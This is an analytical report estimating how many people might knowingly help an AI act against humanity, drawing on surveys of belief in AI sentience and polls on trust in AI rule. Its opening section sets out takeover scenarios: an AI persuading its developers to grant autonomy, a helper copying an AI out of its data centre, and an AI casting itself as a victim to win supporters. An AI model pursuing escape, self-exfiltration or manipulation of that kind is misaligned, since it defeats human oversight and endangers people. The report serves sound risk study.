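# Estimating how many people would knowingly side with an AI against humans

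## Defining who counts as siding with an AI

Some accounts of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) describe a system that acts against people with the help of humans who know what it is doing. No known survey directly measures how many people would give such help, so an estimate has to rest on indirect evidence: surveys about whether AI systems have feelings and deserve moral concern, polls that compare trust in AI with trust in human institutions, and the record of how often people have committed themselves to fringe causes.

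### Why the number matters

An AI system runs on machines that people own, guard and can switch off. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that his team had concluded an AI would need to do four things to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade people to help it while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep going after society had begun to collapse.

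An AI could get a good deal done through people who don't know they are helping it. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, responds to the objection that an AI has no body by arguing that people already do plenty of things on behalf of others they have never met. A courier or a contract laboratory, for example, could work for an AI without knowing who the client was. But a knowing helper would not quit when the AI's involvement came out, and could lie to investigators.

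The harm people could do by siding with an AI depends on their positions as well as their number. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), an AI might win public support by cultivating emotional attachment, or it might persuade its own developers to give it more autonomy and resources. The second route needs very few people. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people hold posts from which one person could do serious harm, for example by copying an AI system out of the data centre that holds it. If a share p of them would knowingly help, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is about 10% if p is one in 10,000, and 63% if p is one in 1,000. The lower rate, applied to the world's roughly six billion adults, gives 600,000 people, most of whom have no access to anything useful to an AI. Whether p is the same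 inside those posts as outside is unknown. Vetting should lower it, but enthusiasm for AI among people who choose to work on it could raise it.

Human helpers may matter less to an AI over time. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, warns that military and political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them and seize power without human supporters. That scenario concerns people using AI, but the same reasoning applies to an AI acting against humans. An AI that can run its own robots and factories has less use for volunteers, so the number of people willing to help it matters most before such machines are common.

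### The definition

This report uses *committed supporter* narrowly, to mean a person who knows that an AI is acting against the interests of people in general and helps it anyway, out of conviction or attachment, while accepting some loss or risk.

Knowing means understanding, at least in outline, what the AI is trying to do. This excludes an unwitting courier, as well as a scientist whom the AI has convinced that the work will cure a disease. Someone so fond of an AI that they dismiss good evidence against it is harder to classify. They count once they accept the evidence and continue anyway. Until then they belong with the deceived, even if their fondness is partly why they were deceived. An observer couldn't reliably tell whether such a person had accepted the evidence, so any real count would be imprecise here.

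Siding with an AI means helping it for its own sake or for the sake of its aims. This excludes people who help only for wages or because the AI threatens them. A believer who accepts payment still counts if they would have helped for nothing. Bribery and blackmail might bring an AI more helpers than conviction would, but opinion surveys are little use for estimating how many, because the number depends on how much money and leverage the AI has.

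"Against humans", the hardest phrase to define, here means against the interests of people in general, which include staying alive and keeping a say in their own future. Someone who helps an AI escape from the company that runs it is acting against the company, and counts as a committed supporter only if they also know that the AI means to harm or subjugate people at large. Peter Mawhorter (2025) expresses strong sympathy for AI without meeting that definition in *The Hypocrisy of “AI Alignment” Talk*, a statement on a Wellesley College web page. Mawhorter would welcome AI "comrades" but wants neither AI overlords nor AI slaves, and promises to help either of those become comrades. Judging by that statement, Mawhorter might well side with an AI against its owner but would not side with it against people in general.

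Some people think rule by AI would be good for everybody. A voter who wants an elected government to hand some decisions to an AI is not siding against humans in any useful sense. But a person who knowingly helps an AI take power by force or fraud does count, even if they sincerely expect everyone to be happier afterwards, because people in general would have lost their say. A stricter definition that required the helper to wish people harm would produce a much smaller estimate.

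### Five levels of support

Support for an AI comes in degrees, and the available evidence mostly concerns the weaker ones. Five levels are enough to keep them apart:

1. **A belief favourable to AI.** A person tells a pollster that chatbots can suffer.
2. **A wish that AI should decide or govern.** A person would rather have an AI set the national budget than the legislature.
3. **A statement that one would back the AI in a conflict.** A person writes on a forum that, if it came to a fight, they would be with the machines.
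4. **Lawful help.** A person who knows that an AI is trying to take control from people spreads its appeals and pays for computers for it to run on, in a place where no law forbids this.
5. **Help that breaks the law or carries a serious personal cost.** A technician who knows the same thing disables a data centre's alarms so that the AI can copy itself elsewhere, and risks prison for it.

Committed supporters are the people at levels 4 and 5 who know what the AI is doing. We have to check for this knowledge separately, because people can act in similar ways without it. For example, a campaigner who raises money for AI rights without knowing that the AI plans to harm anyone is doing something very similar to the level 4 example, but is not a committed supporter. People also don't always move through the levels in order. Someone deeply attached to one particular AI could reach level 5 without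 ever having wanted machines to govern.

Some behaviour that looks like support does not reach even the first level. *How many people are polite to AI*, in the magazine Government Technology, reported a survey of more than 1,000 people by the publisher Future. About half of the US respondents used AI, 67% of those users were polite to it, and 12% of the polite users said they did it in case of a robot uprising, hoping that the robots would spare them. That is about 4% of the US respondents. Some were surely joking, and the others were polite out of fear, which is different from taking an AI's side.

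### The earliest number

The first figure even loosely related to this question seems to come from Hugo de Garis, who was then building artificial brains at Xiamen University in China. In *The Artilect War*, a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, de Garis (2008) predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build "artilects", godlike machines with trillions of trillions of times the capacity of a human mind. "Cosmists" would favour building them and "Terrans" would oppose it, and late in this century the two groups would fight a war that killed billions.

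De Garis usually ended talks on the subject by asking the audience to vote yes or no on whether humanity should build such machines even though they might one day choose to exterminate us. Audiences generally split around 50/50, though some split 60/40 and others 40/60. De Garis gave no audience sizes, dates or places, and such round figures look more like impressions than counts. The wording of the question may also have changed. In a later essay, *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), de Garis describes asking audiences which of the two views they sympathized with more, and again reports an even split.

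A yes vote means accepting the risk of building the machines, so the result doesn't show that half of humanity would side with them. Someone who puts the chance of extermination at 2%, and expects great benefits otherwise, can vote yes and still fight the machines if they turn on humanity. The glossary of a 2001 draft of a book by de Garis, also titled *The Artilect War*, defines a Cosmist as someone prepared to run the risk in order to see the machines built, and the "artilect war" as a war between two groups of humans over whether to build them. The vote sorted people into sides for that war. It did not ask about a war between humans and the machines, which the glossary calls a "species dominance war".

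In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), de Garis ranks human extinction as a lesser tragedy than never building the machines, which is about as strong a preference for AI over people as anyone has published. Yet de Garis also explains in the essay that a true Cosmist would quietly get on with the work, and that he spoke up to give humanity the chance to stop the machines while it still could. A person can therefore hold this extreme value and still spend years warning humanity about the machines.

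These audiences also can't stand in for a population, because people choose whether to attend a lecture on godlike machines, and who attends depends heavily on the lecture. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. They answered a different question from de Garis's listeners, but it seems very unlikely that they would have split evenly on whether to build such machines.

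### Shared aims and personal attachment

*A.I love you: AGI and Human Traitors* directly addresses the question of willing helpers. It was posted in April 2025 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, under the pen name Pilot Pillow. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work.) The essay was half an April Fools' joke and drew little attention, with one point and two comments listed on the forum's *April Fools’ Day* page, but its idea is serious. Pillow argues that discussions of AI risk tend to picture either an AI that acts alone or one that manipulates people who would recoil if they saw its real purpose, and that they leave out people who would see that purpose and help.

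Pillow divides these people into those who agree with the AI's goals and those who care about the AI itself, whatever its goals. Suppose an AI seizes control of nuclear weapons to force the world to make paperclips. One person might help because they think a single owner of all the weapons would at least bring peace. Another might not care about paperclips but fight for the AI as they would for a close friend. A person can be both, but Pillow worries more about the second group, who would be the most devoted and the hardest to detect.

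This distinction matters for an estimate because the two groups would appear in different data. People who share an AI's aims might show up in polls on whether machines should govern or whether they matter morally. A person in love with a chatbot may hold ordinary opinions on both questions and would show up, if at all, in data on companion apps. Pillow could not put a number on either group, and the draft sat unfinished for about two years because of problems with the section containing the figures. Pillow suggests that a real answer would require conversation records from companion chatbots, which most users would prefer to keep private.

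### Terms used in the estimate

A *ceiling* is a figure that the true number is unlikely to exceed. If people would side with an AI only when they believed it had feelings, the share who believe this would be a ceiling on the share who side with it. But people could also side with an AI because they share its goals, without believing it has feelings, and this ceiling doesn't include them.

A *base rate* is how often something happened in comparable past cases. An insurer estimating how likely a house is to burn down starts from the number of similar houses that burned last year. The houses the insurer counts as similar are the *reference class*, and most of the judgement goes into choosing it. A wooden house, for example, looks safer when compared with all houses than with other wooden ones. Possible reference classes for people who side with an AI include wartime collaborators and members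 of sects, but no past case involves an AI acting against humanity.

Polls draw respondents from two kinds of panel. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed themselves up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. For a *probability panel*, the polling organisation picks people at random, for instance by drawing home addresses from a list, and invites them to join. Random selection lets statisticians work out how far a result may be off by chance. They can't reliably do this with an opt-in panel, and some of its members click through the questions as fast as they can to collect the reward. These careless answers may do little damage to a poll on a close election, but they can ruin an estimate of something that perhaps one person in a thousand would do.

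This report starts with surveys on AI sentience and trust in AI, corrects them for careless answers, and estimates how many people with an extreme opinion act on it. It then makes comparisons with past groups and counts people already devoted to an AI. Finally, it adjusts for the scenario and the date and gives a combined range.

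## Reading surveys on whether AI is sentient and deserves moral concern

Someone who helps an AI because they think people are mistreating it will usually believe that it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. In US surveys, between 11% and 20% of people believe this about today's AI, depending on who answers. That share is therefore an upper limit on how many people in the US would help an AI for this reason.

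### How many people think AI is already sentient

The longest series comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, began in late 2021. In that first wave, 18% of 1,232 US adults thought sentient AI already existed. Two more waves in 2023 brought the total to 3,500 respondents, and about one in five that year thought some AI was sentient. In the 2024 wave, 17% of 1,099 people answered yes, 45% no and 38% "not sure", according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025 but gives no results. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a similar figure from Scott and colleagues, who found that around 20% of a representative sample of US adults thought sentient AI and human-level AI already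 existed.

The AIMS share hardly moved between 2021 and 2024, which is a little suspicious because ChatGPT came out in between. Perhaps some of the people who say yes would say it no matter what AI was like.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for probabilities instead. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view on the world, which includes seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. The median member of the public put the chance that AI systems had it at 5%, and the median researcher at 1%. The estimates were this low even though the definition is broader than sentience, which might have made people more willing to attribute subjective experience to AI.

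The averages were much higher, at 16% for the public and 12% for the researchers, because a minority gave large numbers. If a share s of the public put the chance at 50% or more, they alone would add at least 50 × s percentage points to the average. The public's average was 16.3%, so s is at most 16.3/50, or about 33%. The same calculation gives a limit of 25% for the researchers. The true shares are probably well below these limits, but the limits don't depend on how anyone interprets a yes-or-no question.

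The researchers' views are relevant because some of them work close to powerful AI systems, where one person helping an AI could do the most damage. They were more sceptical than the public about present-day AI, but also less wary of creating a system with experiences. Among the researchers, 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system, compared with 41% of the public.

A much larger number comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that regularly questions people in more than 70 countries about AI. According to its research director, Zarinah Agnew, 36.3% of 1,023 participants had experienced moments when an AI seemed "genuinely conscious or understanding". The "or" makes this hard to use, because someone who merely felt that a chatbot had grasped their question could say yes. Asked what had given them this impression, 45 participants agreed that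 the AI had given the feedback they expected, and 38 that it had selected the tasks they needed, both of which describe useful software. The regional differences are more informative. Participants from Arabic-speaking regions firmly rejected the idea of AI consciousness, while those from Southern Europe were open to it, so an American percentage shouldn't be applied to the whole world.

### How the wording moves the answer

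The table lists the main results, from questions about what exists now to questions about how people ought to treat a sentient AI. The moral questions come from the first AIMS wave, which *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes in detail.

| Question | Respondents | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does sentient AI exist? | US adults, 2024 | 17% yes | Pauketat and colleagues |
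| Is sentient AI possible? | US adults, 2024 | 35% yes, 25% no, 40% not sure | Pauketat and colleagues |
| How likely is it that AI has subjective experience now? | US adults, 2024 | median 5% | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Has AI ever seemed conscious or understanding to you? | People in many countries | 36% yes | Agnew |
| Does sentient AI deserve respect? | US adults, 2021 | 75% agree | Pauketat and colleagues |
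| Does sentient AI belong in the moral circle? | US adults, 2021 | 48% agree | Pauketat and colleagues |
| Should sentient AI have legal rights? | US adults, 2021 | 37% agree | Pauketat and colleagues |

The last three questions concern a hypothetical being, so a person who is sure that no machine will ever feel anything can still agree that one that did would deserve respect. The 75% therefore doesn't show that three quarters of Americans side with AI. Agreement also falls by half between respect, which requires nothing of people, and legal rights, which would restrict what they may do. Results from 2023 were similar, with 71% for respect and 38% for legal rights.

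These percentages are also higher because the researchers include people who only "somewhat agree" and leave out everyone who chose "no opinion". If 10% of respondents had no opinion on legal rights, for example, 38% of the rest would be 34% of all respondents.

Surveys disagree about how many people support banning sentient AI, partly because they count answers differently. In AIMS, support for a ban was 58% in 2021 and 66% in 2024, and the published figures for 2023 are 62% and 69%. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, only 41% of the public agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. But that survey's scale had a neutral midpoint and an "I don't know" option, while the AIMS scale has no midpoint. Among people in the Dreksler survey who took a side, 57% (41/72) were against building such AI, which is close to the lower AIMS figures. Fewer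 people in the Dreksler survey supported a government ban, with 31% in favour and 41% against, so support also depends on who would forbid it.

When people expect AI to become sentient depends on how the question is asked. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues asked Americans whether AI could ever be sentient, and the answers split between yes, no and "not sure". When asked how many years it would take, most of those who didn't rule it out said 20 or fewer. People who would otherwise say they don't know seem to give confident-looking answers when asked for a number.

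### Who answers

In the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues also put the AIMS questions to a second group of 1,510 US adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Many academic studies of attitudes to AI recruit there. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. On Prolific, 11% thought sentient AI existed, compared with 17% in the main sample, and 57% supported a ban on developing it, compared with 66%. Prolific respondents also showed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat.

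The six-point gap on whether sentient AI exists is too large to be due to chance. After adjusting for how closely each group matched the census, the researchers put the effective sample sizes at 1,023 and 1,269, which makes the standard error of the difference about 1.5 points. Familiarity with AI probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups either. In the Prolific group, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the main sample. But within the data, people with more exposure to AI showed more moral concern, so the Prolific group's greater exposure should have raised its concern. Age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI together explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so a researcher can't turn a Prolific result into a national one by reweighting it for these characteristics.

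The main sample, which its makers call nationally representative, matches the census on age, sex, region, race, education and income, while Prolific matches on fewer of these. But the main sample also came from commercial survey panels that fill quotas, not from a random draw of addresses, so its members may still think differently from demographically similar people outside the panels. In the discussion beneath the EA Forum copy of *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, one commenter declines to call either sample better and points out that online samples may have biases nobody has identified.

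Another reason to doubt the higher figures is that the main sample scored higher on all six attitude scales the researchers compared, including both concern for AI and fear of it. People can sincerely hold both attitudes, but respondents who tend to agree with any statement they are shown would produce the same pattern. So 11% deserves to be taken as seriously as 17% as the ceiling, at least until someone has corrected both figures for careless answers.

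### Weighing an AI against people

Knowing that someone believes an AI can suffer doesn't help much in predicting what they would do if its interests clashed with people's. A few surveys and experiments present participants with something closer to that choice, but none involves an AI acting against humanity.

In the 2021 wave of AIMS, Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AIs should be subservient to humans, and 80% of those with an opinion agreed. The other 20% may include people whom the sentience questions miss. Someone who wants AI to rule or replace humanity could hardly also want it to be subservient, whether or not they think it feels anything. So the 20% is a rough upper bound for people who would side with an AI because they share its aims. The bound is very loose, because the 20% would presumably also include people like Mawhorter, who wants AI systems to be neither overlords nor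 slaves. It also doesn't cover someone who loves one particular chatbot but thinks other AIs should be subservient.

In the same wave, more people supported a global ban on developing sentient AI than a ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent, which hints that concern for AI may weaken when it becomes inconvenient. Pauketat and colleagues warn that the word "consent" may have seemed odd when applied to a machine. Still, the result fits with Dreksler and colleagues' finding that support for protecting the welfare of AI with subjective experience was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Their respondents were least willing to give such AI autonomy or political rights, which an AI would need to stop answering to people.

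People's behavior can differ from their survey answers. *Moral Concern for AI* describes an experiment in which 498 US participants played three rounds of a game with GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model. In each round, players could harm the AI for a small cash bonus or leave it alone. It vividly simulated suffering if they harmed it and thanked them if they didn't. Although players mostly doubted that AI could suffer, they turned down the money slightly more than half the time, choosing harm in an average of only 1.4 of the three rounds. They also became less willing to do harm as the game went on.

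This is a problem for a ceiling based on belief in sentience, because it suggests that people will make a sacrifice for an AI that they don't think is conscious. But they gave up only a small bonus of their own to avoid an unpleasant scene, which is very different from letting other people be harmed.

Earlier experiments point the other way. Their co-author Jurgis Karpus, a philosopher and game theorist at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, described them to The Next Web (2021). One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but betrayed it far more often. The pleading in the later game may explain the difference. An AI that visibly suffers and says thank you may get kinder treatment than one that only makes good moves, which would matter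 if an AI were choosing how to approach possible helpers.

The closest match for the question of replacement is an online survey that accompanied *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), visitors could say who should be in control if superintelligence arrives and which of 12 possible futures they preferred. In one of these futures, AIs take humanity's place and people come to regard them as worthy descendants. The sample is large, with 14,866 responses in the first count, but like the audiences that de Garis polled, it can't represent a population, because the respondents had sought out a survey about a book on superintelligence. Preferring that AIs peacefully succeed humanity is also different from being willing to help an AI that is taking over by force.

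### From moral status to taking sides

There is a serious argument that belief in AI sentience could lead people to support a dangerous AI. According to *AI and Consciousness*, if more people come to believe that AI systems are conscious, they could treat them as having moral status, that is, as mattering for their own sake. They might then demand rights for AI systems, such as a right to go on existing. The paper cites work by Bengio and Elmoznino and by Bostrom and Shulman for the concern that enforcing such rights indiscriminately could eventually put humanity's existence at risk. Someone who thinks that switching off an AI kills it has a reason to prevent this, even when switching it off is the only way to stop it.

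Someone who believes an AI is sentient might get in the way, but they are not yet a committed supporter, since they may think the AI is harmless. Several more things would have to be true of the same person before they would knowingly help the AI against people in general.

People who side with an AI out of concern for its welfare must think that this particular AI is sentient. AIMS respondents said whether they thought any sentient AI existed, and someone who answered yes may have been thinking of their own chatbot companion or a secret laboratory project. That person may feel no concern for a different AI that has seized a power grid.

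People must also be confident enough that an AI is sentient for the belief to affect how they behave. Dreksler and colleagues asked how sure people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%, while the median estimate for present-day AI was 5%. Most people are therefore far from their own threshold. But thresholds varied widely, and a person who needs only 10% confidence could feel obliged to an AI while answering "not sure" to the AIMS survey question about whether it is sentient.

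For moral concern to lead someone to side with an AI, they must also think its interests outweigh those of the people it threatens. This step in the inference looks weakest, because people can care about something and still put humans first. Nearly everyone thinks that dogs can suffer, and most people would still shoot a dog that was attacking a child. Americans in the AIMS survey gave animals more moral consideration than they gave sentient AI.

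Finally, the person must keep sympathising with the AI after learning what it has done. Large majorities of both groups in the Dreksler survey thought that an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions and treat others well, so granting an AI moral status gives people grounds to condemn it as well as to protect it. Research on which features of an AI attract moral concern also suggests that people may care most about AIs with good intentions. But a person who already sees AI systems as slaves might regard an attack on humanity as a justified revolt, so evidence of what the AI had done wouldn't necessarily end their sympathy. An AI looking for helpers would also have a strong reason to describe itself as a victim.

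Support for a ban on sentient AI doesn't show that someone would refuse to side with one, so we can't lower the ceiling by excluding the ban's supporters. Doing so would give a ceiling of about 6%, if 17% of people think AI is sentient, 34% don't support a ban, and the two opinions are unrelated. But people can want a ban for opposite reasons. One person may fear sentient AI, while another wants to spare it a life of suffering and might well defend it once it existed. In the 2021 data, caution about developing sentient AI had no correlation with moral concern for it, which is what we would expect if the ban's supporters included both kinds of people. Fear is certainly common. In the Dreksler survey, 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14% disagreed.

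### What kind of ceiling this gives

The surveys put a ceiling of about 17% to 20% on the share of American adults who would side with an AI because they think it is a suffering being, or 11% if the Prolific sample is more accurate. In a country with roughly 265 million adults, 17% is about 45 million people. That figure counts everyone who holds the belief, which is only the first of the five levels of support, so the committed supporters at levels 4 and 5 must be a small part of it.

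Existing data could bring the figure down. In 2021 the same 1,232 people answered the questions on whether sentient AI exists, whether it belongs in the moral circle and whether AI should be subservient. If their answers were unrelated, the share who believed in sentient AI, included it in the moral circle and rejected subservience would be 0.18 × 0.48 × 0.20, or about 1.7%, which is 21 people in that sample. But the answers are surely related, since a person who thinks AI has feelings is more likely to care about it and to object to its servitude. The real overlap is therefore probably larger than 1.7%, though it can't exceed 18%. The Sentience Institute has published the data, so anyone could count the people who gave all three answers. With so few of them, a handful of careless respondents could change the result a lot.

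The ceiling is also not strict, even for people moved by sympathy. The players who spared GPT-4o mostly didn't think it could suffer, and 38% of AIMS respondents were unsure whether sentient AI existed. Some of those who are unsure might help an AI just in case. Opinions could also change quickly if an AI tried to change them. Agnew's project asked people what would convince them that an AI was conscious. Spontaneous questions that suggested curiosity were somewhat or very convincing to 58%, an AI discussing its own goals to 50%, and statements of empathy to 37%. Agnew observes that leading AI models can already do most of what people say would convince them.

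The number of people who believe AI is sentient doesn't limit how many would side with it for other reasons. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible future in which more people come to want humanity destroyed. Some want justice for past atrocities or an end to human suffering, others enjoy the power, and others like the idea of a fresh start in which AI replaces a flawed species. None of these motives requires believing that the AI feels anything. The paper doesn't estimate how many such people there would be, but it notes that some groups already openly call for human extinction, such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. Someone who thinks a machine would run the world better than politicians do doesn't need to believe it has feelings either, and is more likely to show up in a poll about trust.

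## Reading polls that compare trust in AI with trust in human institutions

The share of people who say they want something like AI rule ranges from under 4% to 75% in published polls, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions. Support is high when pollsters offer AI as a replacement for unpopular politicians, and low when people can also choose to make the decision themselves.

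### Trust in chatbots and in elected representatives

The most widely repeated figures come from Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's online surveys of about 1,000 people at a time in some 70 countries. The project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarizes seven rounds, reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, which covers the fourth round, 58% is the share who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% said the same of elected officials.

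Two percentages like these can't show how many people rank one thing above the other, because they don't show how each person answered both questions. If everyone who trusts elected officials also trusts their chatbot, 30% (58 − 28) trust only the chatbot and so must rank it higher. If the two answers were unrelated, 42% would trust only the chatbot (0.58 × 0.72), 12% only the officials, 16% both and 30% neither. People who trust both or neither could still trust one a little more than the other. Without the paired answers, the share who rank the chatbot higher could be anything from 30% to 100%. The project has published its data, so anyone could count the pairs.

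The 58% in the headline probably began as the plain trust figure. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* bases the same claim on a different question, whether AI could make better decisions than government representatives, and fewer than four in ten people agreed. The plain trust figure also varies by source. Agnew gives 56.6%, the summary of the seven rounds gives 55%, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50% for three pooled rounds. If the fourth round was at 58%, the other two rounds in that pool must have averaged about 46%, a bigger difference than chance would produce with 1,000 people a round.

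Trusting a chatbot more than a politician is also weak evidence of wanting the chatbot to govern. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), a newsletter article, calls the comparison "apples-to-oranges". A chatbot answers one person's questions, and that person can switch to another chatbot at any time. A representative has to weigh the interests of a whole district, including people who voted for someone else. Family doctors ranked above chatbots in the same surveys, but that doesn't mean people want family doctors to govern.

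The project's participants are hardly typical of the world's population either. Those in the ninth round were recruited through Prolific, and 67% were under 35. The project itself warns that the series is not a nationally representative poll. Americans seem more suspicious of AI. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of the 198 categories that the polling company Morning Consult tracks. But that ranking is for AI as an industry, and participants in Global Dialogues also trusted AI companies much less than chatbots (35% against 57%).

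AI can also score higher than a government in a trust poll without scoring very high. In November 2025 the firm Proof Strategies asked 1,501 US adults which sources of information they trusted. The magazine GovTech reported that 37% trusted AI searches and 31% trusted the US government, but 51% trusted local television.

The Global Dialogues question most relevant to governing is whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. Between 37% and 38% of respondents agreed in the 2025 rounds, and 36.6% agreed in the ninth round. The results are much steadier than the trust figure, and the question compares AI with politicians directly. But it measures only who people think would make better decisions, and someone can think AI would do so without wanting it to decide.

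### The 3.7% who would let an AI decide

Far fewer people choose AI when the question is who should decide. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* mentions that only 3.7% of people would let AI make the actual choice, but it omits the survey question and is mostly about seven earlier rounds. The figure comes from the ninth round, in which the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. The project's write-up paraphrases the question as how people "would most like community decisions handled". It reports that 3.7% chose "an AI deciding on their behalf", 8.4% chose a human deciding for them, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide.

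Of the 36.6% who thought AI could decide better than their representatives, at most about one in ten picked AI as the decision-maker, because only 3.7% of all respondents did.

Only 12.1% of respondents wanted anyone, human or machine, to decide for them, and three in ten of those chose the machine. The 3.7% figure is therefore low largely because people dislike having others decide for them, and it should not be read as the share who prefer AI to human rulers. The question was also about community decisions, in which ordinary people can imagine taking part. People who want a say over their local park might still be happy to leave a more technical decision, such as setting interest rates, to a computer.

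Other answers from the ninth round show how support changes with the role that AI would play:

| What the AI would do | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Send a report on how a decision affects one's household | 77% would be more likely to take part |
| Help people understand the issues while they decide | 50% |
| Look for common ground whenever that might be useful | 38% |
| Apply existing rules quickly, in place of a longer meeting | 33% |
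| Represent a person's arguments | 27% |
| Find common ground that becomes the basis for new rules | 14% |
| Attend a meeting in a person's place | 10% |
| Decide on people's behalf | 4% |

The rows come from different questions, so the decline from one to the next isn't perfectly comparable. The project also asked about higher-stakes decisions and told participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 71% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 66% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The other 34% didn't rule out AI as a lawmaker, though some of them may have been unsure. That 34% is close to the share who think AI could decide better than politicians, and about nine times the share who chose to have it decide for their community.

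### The Rasmussen and Heartland poll

A poll of young American voters found far more support for AI rule. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, the polling company Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, surveyed 1,496 likely voters under 40. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) lists the answers to three proposals:

| Proposal | Support | Strongly support | Oppose |
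|---|---|---|---|
| Take power from most human lawmakers and let AI control the majority of public policy | 41% | 20% | 49% |
| Revise the Constitution so that AI determines the rights of individuals and families | 36% | 15% | 56% |
| Let AI control all of the world's largest militaries | 35% | 15% | 56% |

Each question opened with a reason to say yes. In the first, respondents read or heard that "many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness" of government officials, agencies and politicians. The second began with dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. The third mentioned the war in Ukraine and gave AI command "with the express purpose of reducing the number of people who die". All three asked respondents to suppose that AI continues to improve. None included a reason to say no, or an option for humans and AI to share power. The Washington Times (2025) left out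 the sentences about unhappiness with government when it quoted the first question, so its readers saw a more neutral version than the respondents did.

In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute describes the results as an "AI strong man mentality" among young Americans and a danger to any society that values liberty. The toplines list StoppingSocialism.com as Rasmussen's partner, and the same survey found that most voters under 40 wanted a democratic socialist as the next president. A large share willing to give up on elected government fits Heartland's warning about where young people are heading, so the sponsor had a use for a high number. That is a reason to be wary of the question wording, but not to think anyone altered the answers.

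Rasmussen says it surveyed these voters by telephone and online, with fieldwork by Pulse Opinion Research, but it doesn't say in its release how many people answered online or how it recruited them. Voters under 40 are hard to reach by telephone, so the online share may well be large. The stated margin of error of 3 percentage points means little if many respondents came from an opt-in panel, where young people are especially likely to report opinions they don't hold.

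Support fell only from 41% for giving AI control of public policy to 35% for giving it control of every major army, which seems odd because handing over the armies is far more frightening. Perhaps a third of young voters really would give AI almost any power, but many of them may have been expressing a general mood, or agreeing with whatever the poll asked next, without thinking much about armies.

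Another poll supports the second explanation. Rasmussen found that 40% of voters aged 18 to 24 would let AI control the world's largest militaries. Someone who would allow that should hardly object to one military using AI to select targets. Yet in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 24% of Generation Z Americans (born from 1997 to 2008) supported this and 69% opposed it. Several differences between the polls could explain the gap. Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers, used live interviewers, surveyed adults in general, and asked about the present without promising fewer deaths. Whichever difference matters most, the 40% figure seems to depend too much on how the poll was done to be treated as a settled wish for military rule by AI.

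### Replacing members of parliament

European polls on AI and politicians vary just as much. The best known come from IE University in Spain, which in January 2019 polled 2,500 adults in several western European countries. A quarter said they would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions, as reported in the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*

Two years later, IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reported majority support in Europe for a proposal milder than its headline. Researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to respondents' data. According to NBC Washington, 51% of Europeans were in favour, as were 75% of people in China, while 60% of Americans were against. A parliament with some AI members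 could still have a human majority, so a person could support the proposal without wanting to be ruled by machines.

Support also varied widely among the European countries behind the 51% figure. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% of respondents in the United Kingdom, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany were opposed, so support in some of the other countries must have been well above half. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, each country had about 250 respondents and a margin of error of around 6 points. The rise from 25% in 2019 to 51% in 2021 isn't a trend, because the 2019 question was about AI replacing politicians as policymakers, while the 2021 question was about AI taking some of their seats.

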